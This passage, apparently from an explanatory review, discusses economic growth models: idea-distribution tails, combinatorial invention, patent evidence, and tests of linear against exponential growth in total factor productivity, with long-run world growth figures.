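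In this model, people keep doing research because population growth makes each patent more valuable, which offsets the falling chance of obtaining one. If the population stops growing, research eventually stops. When the model's parameters were chosen to fit econometric estimates of 1/β, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. Kortum reported that these estimates were generally below 0.1, which would put β above 10.

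### Thinner and thicker tails

The same exponential increase in draws gives linear growth if the tail is exponential:

F̄(x) = e^(−θx)

Setting this equal to 1/K gives a record of about (ln K)/θ. Suppose θ = 1. The record is then about 6.9 after 1,000 draws, and doubling the number of draws to 2,000 adds ln 2, or about 0.69, which raises productivity by 10%. After a million draws the record is about 13.8, and doubling the number of draws still adds 0.69, but that raises productivity by only 5%. If the number of draws doubles every 35 years, productivity rises by 0.69 in that time, or about 0.02 a year.

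Records arrive just as often as in Kortum's model, but each exceeds the last by the same absolute amount on average. Two economies could therefore have the same number of researchers, ideas and patents, yet one would grow exponentially and the other linearly.

To get exponential growth from a constant number of draws each year, the tail has to be far thicker than a Pareto tail. One that works is the log-Pareto distribution, for which the logarithm of x has a Pareto distribution. In its simplest form,

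F̄(x) = 1 / ln x, for x ≥ e

The logarithm of the record is then roughly proportional to K. If K rises by a constant amount each year, the logarithm of productivity does too, so productivity grows exponentially. Jones uses this to derive the central result of Romer's model, that a constant research effort leads to exponential growth. Kortum had found no distribution that would produce this result because he considered only those for which the record converges in distribution after simple rescaling.

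Such a distribution is hard to believe. The worst idea has a productivity of about 2.7, one in ten exceeds 22,000, and one in a hundred exceeds 10^43. The average random shock to the logarithm of productivity is also infinite. Jones points out that under this distribution firms would differ in size much more than they do, and he regards the derivation as an illustration of his method, not as a realistic model of growth.

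### Ideas as combinations

New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for instance, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models invention on an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to obtain new ones.

Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the mechanism with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas, which researchers can combine with the old ideas and with each other. That creates 6,076 untested pairs for the next round, which yield about 60 more ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for a few rounds, but then the number of untested pairs jumps from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next.

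At that point nobody can test them all, so Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not the supply of potential ideas. If each test costs $1 million, the United States could have tested only 21 million pairs in 2020, even if it had spent its entire GDP on research.

Once this limit applies, growth can settle at a constant percentage rate, because higher output pays for proportionally more tests. But that requires a constant share of the tested combinations to be useful. Growth can stop if combining ideas becomes harder, or become explosive if combining them becomes easier.

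Combination has no effect on the long-run growth rate in Weitzman's model, because there are always more possibilities than anyone can use. Jones gives combination a larger role by pairing it with Kortum's random draws. He treats ideas as recipes made from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so there are K = 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, twenty give more than a million, and 266 give about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

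Every new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. With an exponential tail and θ = 1, each doubling adds about 0.69 to the record, so with N ingredients the record is about 0.69 × N. If N grows exponentially, productivity grows exponentially at the same rate. Exponential growth no longer requires a Pareto tail, because the number of draws grows fast enough to offset the increasing rarity of good ideas.

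In the full model, researchers add ingredients according to an equation of the same form as the idea production function, with N in place of A, so in the long run N grows at λn/(1−φ), where n is the population growth rate. The ability to combine ingredients does not by itself make N grow exponentially. If a constant number of researchers each added a fixed number of ingredients a year, N would grow linearly, K would grow exponentially and, with an exponential tail, productivity would grow only linearly.

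The table shows how productivity grows for different tails and different paths of K, ignoring random variation and constant factors. The last column assumes N grows exponentially at rate g_N.

| Tail | Record after K draws | Constant number of draws a year | K grows exponentially | K = 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, as above | e^K | Exponential | Explosive | Explosive |
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | As t^(1/β) | Exponential, at g_K/β | Explosive |
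| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | Less than exponential | Less than exponential | Explosive |
| Exponential | ln K | As ln t | Linear | Exponential, at g_N |
| Normal | √(ln K) | As √(ln t) | As √t | Exponential, at g_N/2 |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | As ln(ln t) | As ln t | Linear |
| Uniform (has a maximum) | 1 − 1/K | Approaches a ceiling | Approaches a ceiling | Approaches a ceiling |

Combinations produce exponential growth for several common distributions, but not for every thin-tailed one. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has such a thin tail that even 2^N draws give only linear growth. A lognormal tail is slightly too thick for exponential growth, so the growth rate keeps rising.

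The difference between the normal and lognormal rows poses a difficulty for Jones. Clancy defends the normal distribution by arguing that a technology's performance may be something like an average of many influences. But if those influences multiply instead of adding up, performance tends to be lognormally distributed, and growth would be explosive. It is not obvious which description fits a machine or a drug better.

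All these cases also assume that the distribution of possible ideas never changes. Jones argues that this is compatible with new technologies depending on earlier ones, because discoveries can become ingredients of later recipes. The smartphone was always among the possible technologies, but nobody could have invented it before the telephone, radio and semiconductors.

### Whether researchers can search so many combinations

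In Weitzman's model every test uses up resources, whereas in Jones's model a researcher who adds an ingredient learns the productivity of all the new recipes that contain it. Adding the 31st ingredient means evaluating about a billion recipes, and adding the 41st means evaluating about a trillion.

Clancy observes that Jones's result fails if evaluating each recipe uses research resources. An economy can increase those resources exponentially, but the number of possible recipes, 2^N, grows faster than that when N grows exponentially, so researchers could test only an exponentially growing number of them. Productivity would then grow linearly with an exponential tail, and more slowly still with a normal tail. With a normal distribution, researchers need about six draws on average to beat a productivity of 1, but more than three million to beat a productivity of 5.

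Jones answers that researchers may be able to discard most bad recipes immediately and spend time only on good ones. He compares these researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without examining every line of play. In the simplest version of his model, each researcher finds a constant number of record-breaking ideas a year, which seems manageable.

The chess comparison is imperfect because a grandmaster can ignore most moves, which resemble moves that have failed before. In Jones's model the productivity of each recipe is independent of all the others, so researchers learn nothing about one recipe by trying another. If similar recipes had similar productivities, researchers could search more selectively, but they would also make fewer independent draws. Jones leaves that case for later work, though he expects his results to hold if the similarity in productivity fades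 quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, include the difficulty of searching in their model. Each researcher has access to only A^φ of the world's A units of knowledge, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can use 100 units out of 10,000, but only 1,000 out of a million. Those units form 2^(A^φ) combinations. If discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, they are proportional to A^φ, and the model reduces to the ordinary idea production function.

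The supply of ingredients may also be a limit. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, examined US patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that inventors kept producing new combinations at a steady rate but introduced new ingredients much more slowly than before. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, found a similar pattern in patented anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into its functional groups, the standard chemical units that determine its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs recombined known groups. Only 13% introduced a new one, and that share was falling.

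These findings cast doubt on exponential growth in N but do not rule it out. In Jones's model, a combination can itself become an ingredient, whereas by Teng's measure a drug made entirely of known groups adds no ingredient. In Teng's own model, firms have more and more known groups to recombine, so growth continues even as novelty declines. Without recombination, growth would eventually fall to zero.

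### Testing the models with patents and publications

The two models differ in how many valuable ideas they require, where a valuable idea is one that beats the record. The number of these ideas each year is roughly the number of new draws divided by K. In Kortum's model, this ratio is g_K, which is constant. In Jones's model, it is about 0.69 times the number of ingredients that researchers add each year, which grows exponentially. Thin tails make each new record a smaller percentage improvement, so the economy needs more and more of them to keep growing at a constant rate.

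Kortum designed his model to fit a roughly constant number of patents per year. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model, the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in the rate of economic growth, which did not happen.

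The answer depends partly on whose patents one counts. Kortum leaves out foreign inventors because the economy in his model relies entirely on its own research. Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas people use there, wherever those ideas come from. Nearly all of the increase in patents by US inventors came after 1985, when legal reforms may have changed what a patent represents.

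Jones therefore also uses a count of breakthrough patents by Kelly and colleagues, who analysed the text of patents to find those that differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones. Breakthroughs rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than twentyfold over the century. Since 1950 they have grown by an average of 3.9% a year, or 2.0% without computers and electronics. Academic publications have grown by 3.3–4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

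All these series are rising, which favours the combinatorial model. But that model also implies that the number of valuable ideas grows steadily when output does, and the number of breakthrough patents did not grow steadily. It collapsed during the Second World War, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. US output per person did not follow this pattern. Jones attributes the mismatch to long and variable lags and to measurement problems.

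A count can also rise without researchers having more valuable ideas. Firms may patent a larger share of their inventions when courts enforce patents more strictly or competitors build up large portfolios. They may also patent a smaller share, which Kortum considered as a possible explanation for the fall in patents per researcher. The available surveys of research managers did not support this explanation, but he thought the question needed more work. Publication counts similarly depend on how universities reward authors as well as on what researchers discover.

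Patents and economic growth can even move in opposite directions. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), a blog post, presents a study of all US firms' patenting over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, while the part of firms' growth that patents did not account for declined. The rise in patents could mean that ideas became easier to find or that firms began to patent smaller improvements, and we can't tell which from patent counts alone.

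### Evidence about the tail

Other evidence favours Kortum's Pareto tail. With an exponential tail, the best idea is better than the second best by a constant absolute amount on average, so its percentage lead shrinks as productivity rises. If firms can charge more than their costs only because their technology is better than their rivals', so do profit margins and the reward for research. Jones acknowledges that exponential growth would not last in such a market and that his model needs a different explanation of profits. With a Pareto tail, percentage leads and profit margins stay the same on average.

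Direct measurements are scarce. Kortum mentions that in 1965 Scherer fitted a Pareto distribution to the values of patents to their owners. The growth models depend instead on how much an idea raises productivity throughout the economy, which can be very different. Economists also can't observe the part of the tail that matters for future growth, because it consists of ideas that nobody has tried yet.

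We cannot infer the tail from past output either, since different tails can produce the same growth. Productivity growth of 2% a year could have come from a constant number of researchers drawing from a log-Pareto distribution, a growing number drawing from a Pareto distribution with β = 3, or a growing number combining ingredients with an exponential tail. If the number of researchers then stayed constant for a century, productivity would rise 7.4-fold with the log-Pareto tail and 1.9-fold with the Pareto tail. With the exponential tail it would triple if each researcher kept adding the same number of ingredients a year.

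The large increase in researchers since 1950 counts against both the log-Pareto case and Romer's model. It does not distinguish a Pareto tail from a thin tail with combinations, since both require growing research.

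## National productivity records: straight line or exponential curve

Growth models can produce straight lines, exponential curves and many paths in between, so economists have to check which one productivity has followed historically. They usually take exponential growth as the benchmark and call any fall in the percentage rate a slowdown. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argued instead that total factor productivity (TFP), an imperfect measure of technology, has grown along a straight line, so its percentage growth rate was bound to fall. Callum Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, tested this claim more formally in 2026.

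### Forecasts from the middle of the postwar record

In his simplest test, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to US total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. The two fitted the early years about equally well, but after 1983 actual TFP stayed close to the line and fell well short of the curve.

The gap becomes large over a long period. If TFP had started at 1 in 1947 and risen by exactly 0.025 a year, it would have reached 1.9 in 1983 and 2.8 in 2019. An exponential curve through the first two values would have reached 3.6 in 2019, almost 30% too high.

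Philippon got similar results from two data sets. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat's data cover the whole economy and give a yearly increase of 0.0245. Fernald's data, which cover only businesses, give 0.0276 if the benefits of longer schooling count as part of TFP. If they don't, the yearly increase shrinks slightly over time, though not by a statistically significant amount.

In a second test, Philippon imagined a forecaster who updates the trend every year and projects it ten or twenty years ahead. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023), a revised version of the paper, reports the typical errors for postwar US data as a share of average TFP. Additive forecasts had errors of 4.7% at ten years and 6.9% at twenty, compared with 6.4% and 11.2% for exponential forecasts. The additive forecasts also did better when he measured errors in logarithms, which keeps the high TFP of recent years from dominating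 the result.

To see whether luck could explain this, he simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. Growth averaged 1.36% a year, with random shocks of 1.22%, as in the US data. The additive forecasts did better in a quarter of these histories. But their ten-year advantage exceeded 1.5 percentage points, as it did in reality, in only about 2% of all the histories and 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

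These simulations make a constant growth rate look unlikely, but they do not show that TFP grew in a straight line instead. Suppose TFP follows the line and reaches 2.5 after 60 years. A forecaster who projects the average growth rate of the previous 20 years, 1.12%, will predict 2.80 ten years later, when the true value will be 2.75. About 70% of that error arises because growth has already slowed to 1% by the time of the forecast, and the other 30% comes from the upward bend of the exponential forecast. Poor exponential forecasts are therefore mainly evidence that growth slowed, and a single drop in the growth rate in the 1970s would have caused similar errors.

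### The test on data since 1890

Jones and colleagues extended the comparison to US data for 1890–2022, leaving out 1942–1946 because of the war. They also let the trend change over time in both models. In the additive model,

A_t = A_(t−1) + b_t + shock

where A_t is TFP in year t and b_t is the underlying yearly increase. In the exponential model,

A_t = A_(t−1) · (1 + g_t) · shock

where g_t is the underlying growth rate. Both b_t and g_t can drift up or down a little each year. The exponential model can therefore adapt to a slowdown by lowering g_t, but it always assumes that the current percentage rate will continue.

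For each year, the trends were estimated from the data available up to then. Each model then gave a probability distribution for TFP ten years later, and scored well if it had assigned a high probability to the actual value. The full record was used only to estimate the size of the random shocks, and estimating this from the data available at the time gave the same result.

They then used the scores to update a prior, the probability they gave each model before looking at the data. They deliberately favoured the exponential model with a prior of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the additive one. If D is the additive model's lead in the sum of the logarithms of the scores, its updated weight is

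w = 0.1 · e^(γD) / (0.1 · e^(γD) + 0.9)

With γ (gamma) equal to 1, this is the standard rule for updating probabilities. The paper uses a γ of 0.25 so that the weight reacts less to a few lucky forecasts. D then has to exceed 20 before the weight passes 95%.

The additive model's weight stayed near 0.1 until about the 1970s, then rose close to 1 and remained there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. With data from only 1909–1949, the period Robert Solow had studied in 1957, the weights hardly moved from the prior. The paper concludes that Solow's assumption of exponential growth was reasonable given the data he had.

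A simpler comparison uses only the central forecasts, not the probability distributions. The mean squared error of the ten-year forecasts was 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the exponential one. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.26 and 0.40, on a scale where TFP was 1 in 1890 and had passed 8 by the end of the period.

The additive model also did better when the authors used horizons of five or fifteen years, or assumed that the trend tends to return to a long-run average. In another check, they replaced gradual drift with sudden breaks and favored the exponential model by letting its growth rate change twice, while the additive model's yearly increase could change only once. The additive model's weight still approached 1, which partly answers the objection that a one-time drop in growth could explain the exponential model's poor forecasts.

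However, the weight probably overstates how much evidence there is. Ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years share nine years, so a single prolonged slowdown counts against the exponential model many times. Setting γ to 0.25 reduces this problem, but 0.25 is a chosen value, not an estimate of how much independent information the forecasts contain. If D were 20, for example, the weight would be 94% with γ at 0.25 but 45% with γ at 0.1.

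These figures come from a February 2026 draft in which Jones and colleagues claimed strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they now call growth "conditionally additive". This qualification fits a model in which the yearly increase can itself change. Given the current trend, the next increase does not depend on how high TFP already is, but the trend may be different in another era.

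### The jump around 1930

The US TFP record since 1890 follows two straight lines, the second more than three times as steep as the first. In the February draft, the underlying yearly increase is around 0.02 until the 1930s and around 0.07 from 1950 onwards, on a scale where TFP is 1 in 1890. Philippon tested for breaks in the yearly increases and found one, which he dated to 1933, though he considers the exact year uncertain.

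Philippon links the break to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Both technologies date from the late nineteenth century, but he follows economic historians who place much of the resulting progress between the late 1920s and 1950, when engineers perfected piston-engined aircraft and factories gained better machinery and far more electric power. Measured TFP grew quickly even during the Depression because it compares output with the hours people actually worked.

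Because of the jump, yearly increases in TFP were larger when TFP was higher over the full period, as exponential growth requires. The jump may also explain why US output per person stayed close to a constant percentage trend from 1870 even though TFP was linear before and after it. TFP's percentage growth fell gradually before 1930, jumped, and then fell gradually again, so its average over long periods varied much less than its rate from decade to decade.

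To allow for such jumps, Philippon proposed a combined model in which TFP rises in most years by the same amount as the year before. Each year, however, there is a chance, which he puts at 0.5–1%, that a new general-purpose technology such as electricity starts a new era. The yearly increase then changes to a fraction of the TFP level at that point. He estimates this fraction at 3.26% for the 1930 break and at less than 1% for two earlier breaks in British data.

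In this model, growth is linear within an era but exponential on average across many eras. If a new era has a 1% chance of beginning each year, and each one fixes the annual increase at 3.26% of TFP at that time, TFP grows by an average of about 1.2% a year in the very long run. Philippon's evidence that TFP grows linearly for several decades at a time is therefore compatible with exponential growth over centuries. US data contain only one break since 1890, so they provide almost no evidence about how often new eras begin or how large the next increase will be.

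Philippon also argues that exponential growth gives past inventions an implausibly large influence on the present. He imagines that the rise in US growth around 1930, which he puts at 1% to 3.3% a year, had come 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, TFP today would be 58% higher and labour productivity twice as high, whereas under additive growth TFP would be only 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher.

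His example exaggerates the contrast because growth of 3.3% did not last. TFP growth averaged about 1.8% a year between 1933 and 2019, according to his figures. If exponential growth had risen from 1% to 1.8% twenty years earlier, TFP would now be about 17% higher and labour productivity about 27% higher. The exponential model still implies a larger effect, but that effect is not obviously absurd.

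### Other countries

Jones and colleagues repeated their test for the 23 countries in the Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat data, using figures from 1950–2022. The typical ten-year error of the additive forecasts was 57% as large as that of the exponential forecasts in the United States, 37% in Germany, 26% in New Zealand and 81% in Japan.

In one country the additive forecasts did worse, with an error 59% larger. The text of the February draft identifies this country as Ireland, where GDP is a poor guide to national income. But the table shows that it was Greece, and lists Ireland at 58%. Philippon had also singled out Ireland in 2023, saying that both models fitted it poorly. Greece and Ireland are next to each other in the table, so someone may have switched their figures.

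The two models should be easier to tell apart in fast-growing economies, where their curves separate sooner. Taiwan's TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017 along a nearly straight line, and South Korea's path was similar. Philippon found that exponential forecasts greatly overpredicted Taiwan's TFP because they assumed that its rapid percentage growth would continue. The result for China was inconclusive. Its TFP barely grew until about 1980, then rose strongly and accelerated between 2000 and 2010, so the record contains a break like the American one of the 1930s.

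But these 23 countries provide weaker evidence about the growth of knowledge than 23 independent tests would. Most of them were catching up with the United States for at least part of the period. A country that starts far behind can adopt technologies that already exist elsewhere, and its percentage growth slows as it catches up, whether the technological frontier is advancing linearly or exponentially. All 23 also shared events such as the oil shocks of the 1970s.

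A straight line does not fit all of them well either. Philippon measured each region's yearly gains as a percentage of the US level of TFP in 1947:

| Region | Yearly gain, 1947–1990 | Yearly gain, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Denmark | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Sweden | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Euro area | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 2.9% | 1.2% |

The gains were roughly constant in the United States and Denmark and increased in Sweden, but they more than halved in the euro area and Japan. Philippon sees it as an advantage of the additive benchmark that it shows which countries have done worse than their own past, whereas every country seems to have slowed down if economists expect exponential growth. He adds that the end of catch-up growth doesn't fully explain the slowdown in the euro area and Japan. Even so, anyone who had extended the earlier straight lines in 1990 would have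 greatly overestimated TFP in both regions.

### What professional forecasters expect

Professional forecasters have a reason to use whichever model works, even if theorists prefer another. Jones and colleagues therefore examined forecasts of US labour productivity from two sources. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has included ten-year projections since 1992. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, usually projects six to eleven years ahead. The researchers converted both sets of projections into forecasts of TFP and calculated which of the two models explained them better.

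The weight on the additive model was close to 1 for the survey. It also came close to 1 for the Council, but fell after the Council made unusually optimistic projections between 2017 and 2021. The additive model also predicted actual TFP better than the professionals did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

However, the forecasters did not necessarily believe in linear growth. At a trend of 1.2% a year, a linear forecast adds 12% to TFP over ten years and an exponential one adds 12.7%. We can infer little from such a small difference about which shape a forecaster has in mind. Someone who assumed exponential growth but kept lowering the expected rate would make nearly the same ten-year forecasts as someone who assumed linear growth. Philippon answers that the exponential model is of no use to economists if they have to keep revising the growth rate downwards.

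Consumption and investment also cannot settle whether people expect linear or exponential growth. Philippon simulated an economy in which people suddenly learn that TFP will grow from now on, starting at 2% a year. Their consumption immediately rises by 4.3% if they expect linear growth and by 4.7% if they expect exponential growth. Interest rates on 20-year loans rise by 2.7 percentage points with linear growth and 3.2 with exponential growth. These differences would be hard to detect in real data.

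### Why output per hour still curves upwards

If TFP grows linearly, labour productivity grows faster than linearly once capital has adjusted to the higher TFP. Output per hour is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP and α is capital's share of income, or to A^1.5 if α is one third. This assumes that the yearly cost of using a unit of capital stays constant.

The table applies this to an economy in which TFP starts at 1 and rises by 0.025 a year.

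| Year | TFP | Output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour | Growth rate of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.038 | 3.8% |
| 40 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.053 | 1.9% |
| 80 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.065 | 1.3% |
| 120 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.075 | 0.9% |

Each year adds more to output per hour than the year before, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. On a graph, output per hour curves upwards and can easily look exponential. Philippon puts the US gain around 2010 at about $1,560 a year per full-time worker, or $0.87 per hour. When he fitted both kinds of curve to data up to 1983, this one predicted later labour productivity well, while the exponential overpredicted it.

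Living standards can therefore keep rising when TFP grows linearly, and the gains need not be constant. But in the long run, output per person is much lower than it would be with exponential TFP growth. Philippon projected US output per person from 2020 to 2060, assuming that TFP would continue to grow as it had in the previous 40 years. With exponential TFP growth, output per person doubles, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level. With linear TFP growth, it reaches 1.59 times that level, with a range of 1.42 to 1.76.

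The result depends on whether TFP is linear in Solow's form or in the form that multiplies only labour, which equals Solow's TFP raised to the power 1/(1−α). Exponential growth in one form is also exponential in the other, but a straight line in one becomes a curve in the other. If the labour version grew linearly, output per hour would eventually grow linearly too, so its yearly gains would level off.

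Philippon tested several versions of the productivity series using Fernald's data for 1947–2019. Yearly increases showed no significant trend when he used Solow's form and included education, or when he used the labour form and excluded education. They tended to rise when he used the labour form and included education, but not significantly. These series cannot all be straight lines, but 72 years of data were not enough to rule out a straight line for any of them.

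### Trend or volatility

The random shocks in the additive model also keep the same absolute size, so they shrink as a percentage of TFP as TFP rises, whereas in the basic exponential model they stay the same as a percentage. US data fit the additive model better in this respect. Philippon reports that the standard deviation of TFP growth fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it, while the standard deviation of the absolute yearly changes was almost the same in both periods.

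He counts this in favour of additive growth, because economists no longer need a separate explanation for why growth became steadier. But volatility can fall for reasons unrelated to the trend, such as better economic policy or a shift from farming and manufacturing to services. A method that evaluates entire probability distributions can score the additive model higher for getting the volatility right, even if both models describe the trend equally well.

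One critic of the 2022 paper measured how much this matters by calculating likelihood ratios, which Philippon had not reported. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the observed data under two models. With US data since 1954 and constant volatility in each model, the ratio was about 50 in favour of linear growth. Someone who began with no preference between the models would therefore give linear growth a probability of 98%. When the critic allowed volatility to rise or fall steadily over time in both models, the ratio dropped to 1.56, which would reduce that probability to 61%.

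The critic also compared the models on British figures going back to the thirteenth century, using GDP per person to approximate TFP. Both models had breaks, starting from the dates Philippon proposed, and the same number of adjustable parameters. The exponential version fit better by a factor of several thousand. The critic did not trust the exact number, because the software might not have found the best fit for either model. But the comparison suggests that much of the linear model's success over long periods comes from its breaks, which an exponential model can have too.

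Jones and colleagues address the volatility problem in two ways. They compare the models' central forecasts, which leaves volatility out, and the additive model's mean squared error is still less than half the exponential model's. They also re-estimate both models with four periods of different volatility between 1890 and 2022, and the additive weight again approaches 1. Falling volatility therefore cannot be the whole reason for the additive model's success.

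The two sides still disagree about how strong the evidence is, partly because they measure it differently. The critic calculated the probability of each year's TFP given the year before, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. Jones and colleagues add up scores for overlapping ten-year forecasts. These scores are more sensitive to persistent errors, which is useful if neither model is exactly right, but they contain no additional data. Philippon had also found that the result depended on the forecast horizon in his 2023 version, where the data decisively favoured the additive model at every horizon except one year.

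The critic also found the near-tie in data since 1954, whereas the newer test starts in 1890 and includes the jump around 1930. Jones and colleagues did not repeat the volatility check for the postwar years alone or for the other 22 countries. They also did not test the two models with equal numbers of breaks on data from before 1890.

### How much data the test needs

Jones and colleagues calculated that about ten years are enough to tell linear from exponential growth, but they assumed that yearly shocks do not accumulate. In the models they estimate, each shock permanently changes the level of TFP. After t years, independent yearly shocks, each with a standard deviation of σ, have a combined standard deviation of σ√t, so the range of possible outcomes widens as the two curves separate.

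Suppose TFP starts at 1 with a known trend of g. The two forecasts are two standard deviations apart when

e^(gt) − 1 − gt = 2σ√t

This assumes shocks of a fixed absolute size. If the shocks are proportional to TFP, as in the exponential model, the gap has to be measured in logarithms and the condition becomes gt − ln(1 + gt) = 2σ√t.

| Initial growth | Size of yearly shocks | Years needed, fixed shocks | Years needed, proportional shocks |
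|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 30 | 47 |
| 1.36% | 1.22% | 37 | 53 |
| 0.7% | 1.1% | about 80 | 125 |

The middle row uses the averages from Philippon's postwar data. The bottom row is closer to other US estimates for the period since 1955, which show slower growth. A postwar record of about 75 years is long enough to separate the two curves with the middle row's figures, but not with the bottom row's. Forecasters also need additional years to estimate the initial trend.

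A straight line and an exponential curve are relatively hard to tell apart in the postwar United States, the most useful economy for studying the technological frontier. They are easier to distinguish when growth is faster, or over a longer period if the trend is stable. But the US trend changed around 1930, and the fastest-growing countries were catching up with richer ones.

### Paths between the two

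A straight line is even harder to tell from a gentle curve. Jones and colleagues say that "there are models with weaker convexity that we could not reject". They present the straight line as a useful approximation and claim to rule out only the strong upward curve of exponential growth.

A quadratic path, in which the square root of TFP grows linearly, is one such intermediate case. The table compares it with the linear and exponential paths. All three rise from 1 in 1947 to 2.875 in 2022, the value TFP reaches if it increases by 0.025 a year.

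| Path | TFP halfway, in mid-1984 | Growth rate in 2022 | TFP in 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.94 | 0.9% | 4.8 |
| Quadratic | 1.82 | 1.1% | 5.7 |
| Exponential | 1.70 | 1.4% | 8.3 |

With yearly shocks of 1.22%, chance would typically move TFP about 0.1 away from its path at the halfway point. The exponential path is 0.24 below the straight line at that point, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Chance could plausibly explain the quadratic path's gap of only 0.12, yet by 2097 the quadratic path would be 20% higher than the straight line.

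Whether TFP follows a straight line or a gentle curve affects what economists conclude about research. If research effort had been constant, a straight line would correspond to φ = 0 in the idea production function, and the quadratic curve to φ = 0.5. But research effort was not constant, so the shape of TFP alone does not determine φ.

### Output per person

Economists have also tested output per person directly, which avoids estimating the capital stock. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, examined real GDP per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. They left out Germany because reunification in 1990 makes its figures hard to compare. In most of the countries, a straight line fitted better than an exponential curve. Where the exponential curve fitted better, the difference was small.

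A good fit to past data is weak evidence that growth follows a particular curve. Philippon fitted both an exponential and a quadratic curve to US GDP per person since 1890. Both appeared to fit well on a graph, and the share of variation they explained differed by only about 1%. Yet by the end of the period the exponential curve was off by about $8,000, or 13% of actual GDP per person.

Lange and colleagues regarded their first comparison as mainly descriptive. A series in which shocks accumulate can look like a smooth trend for decades, and for almost every country their tests gave no strong evidence against such accumulation. They therefore also modelled the yearly changes in GDP per person, which fluctuate around a constant if growth is linear and grow at a constant percentage rate if it is exponential. For each country they tried 50 rates between 0 and 6% and chose the one that best balanced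 accuracy against complexity. They repeated the analysis without the years after 2007, to exclude the financial crisis, and without the 1960s, when much of Europe was still catching up. They concluded that their results cast doubt on exponential growth.

Linear GDP per person would be a more severe slowdown than linear TFP. If capital keeps pace with output and people work the same number of hours, linear TFP makes GDP per person curve upwards. For GDP per person to be linear, TFP would have to grow roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2/3, rising by less each year. But average working hours fell in much of Europe during this period, which slowed the growth of GDP per person without any change in technology. Straight lines in European GDP per person are therefore compatible with linear TFP, and could even be compatible with TFP that curves somewhat upwards.

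Growth paths can be compared by their damping coefficient, which is 0 for exponential growth, 1 for linear growth, and can exceed 1. Groth and colleagues estimated this coefficient for output per person in rich countries. If TFP grows linearly and the capital share is one third, the coefficient for output per hour is 2/3, and output per person has the same coefficient if hours stay constant.

Britain's coefficient, 0.17, is much closer to the 0 of exponential growth than to the 2/3 of linear TFP. Starting from 2.3% a year, growth would fall to 1.9% after 50 years with a coefficient of 0.17, but to 1.3% with a coefficient of 2/3. Germany's coefficient, 1.43, is well above 2/3, though this reflects its rapid recovery from the war.

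## Growth over centuries and the limits on its future

Most productivity statistics cover only the past century or so, which may not be typical. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled estimates of world population and output since prehistory, relying mainly on the economic historian Angus Maddison for output. They imply these average yearly growth rates:

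| Period | World output | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 1–1700 | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1913–2019 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Before 1700, nearly all growth in output came from population growth. Output per person rose by only about 40% in the seventeen centuries to 1700, then more than sixfold between 1913 and 2019. Growth has been steadier at the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimates that frontier output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration.

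The early figures are partly guesswork. Roodman sets income in 10,000 BC at a subsistence level of $400 a year in 1990 prices, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. His error margins are 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Even the direction of change is uncertain. Roodman notes that income rose by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000 according to the method of DeLong (1998), who estimated world output back to one million BC, but fell slightly according to Maddison.

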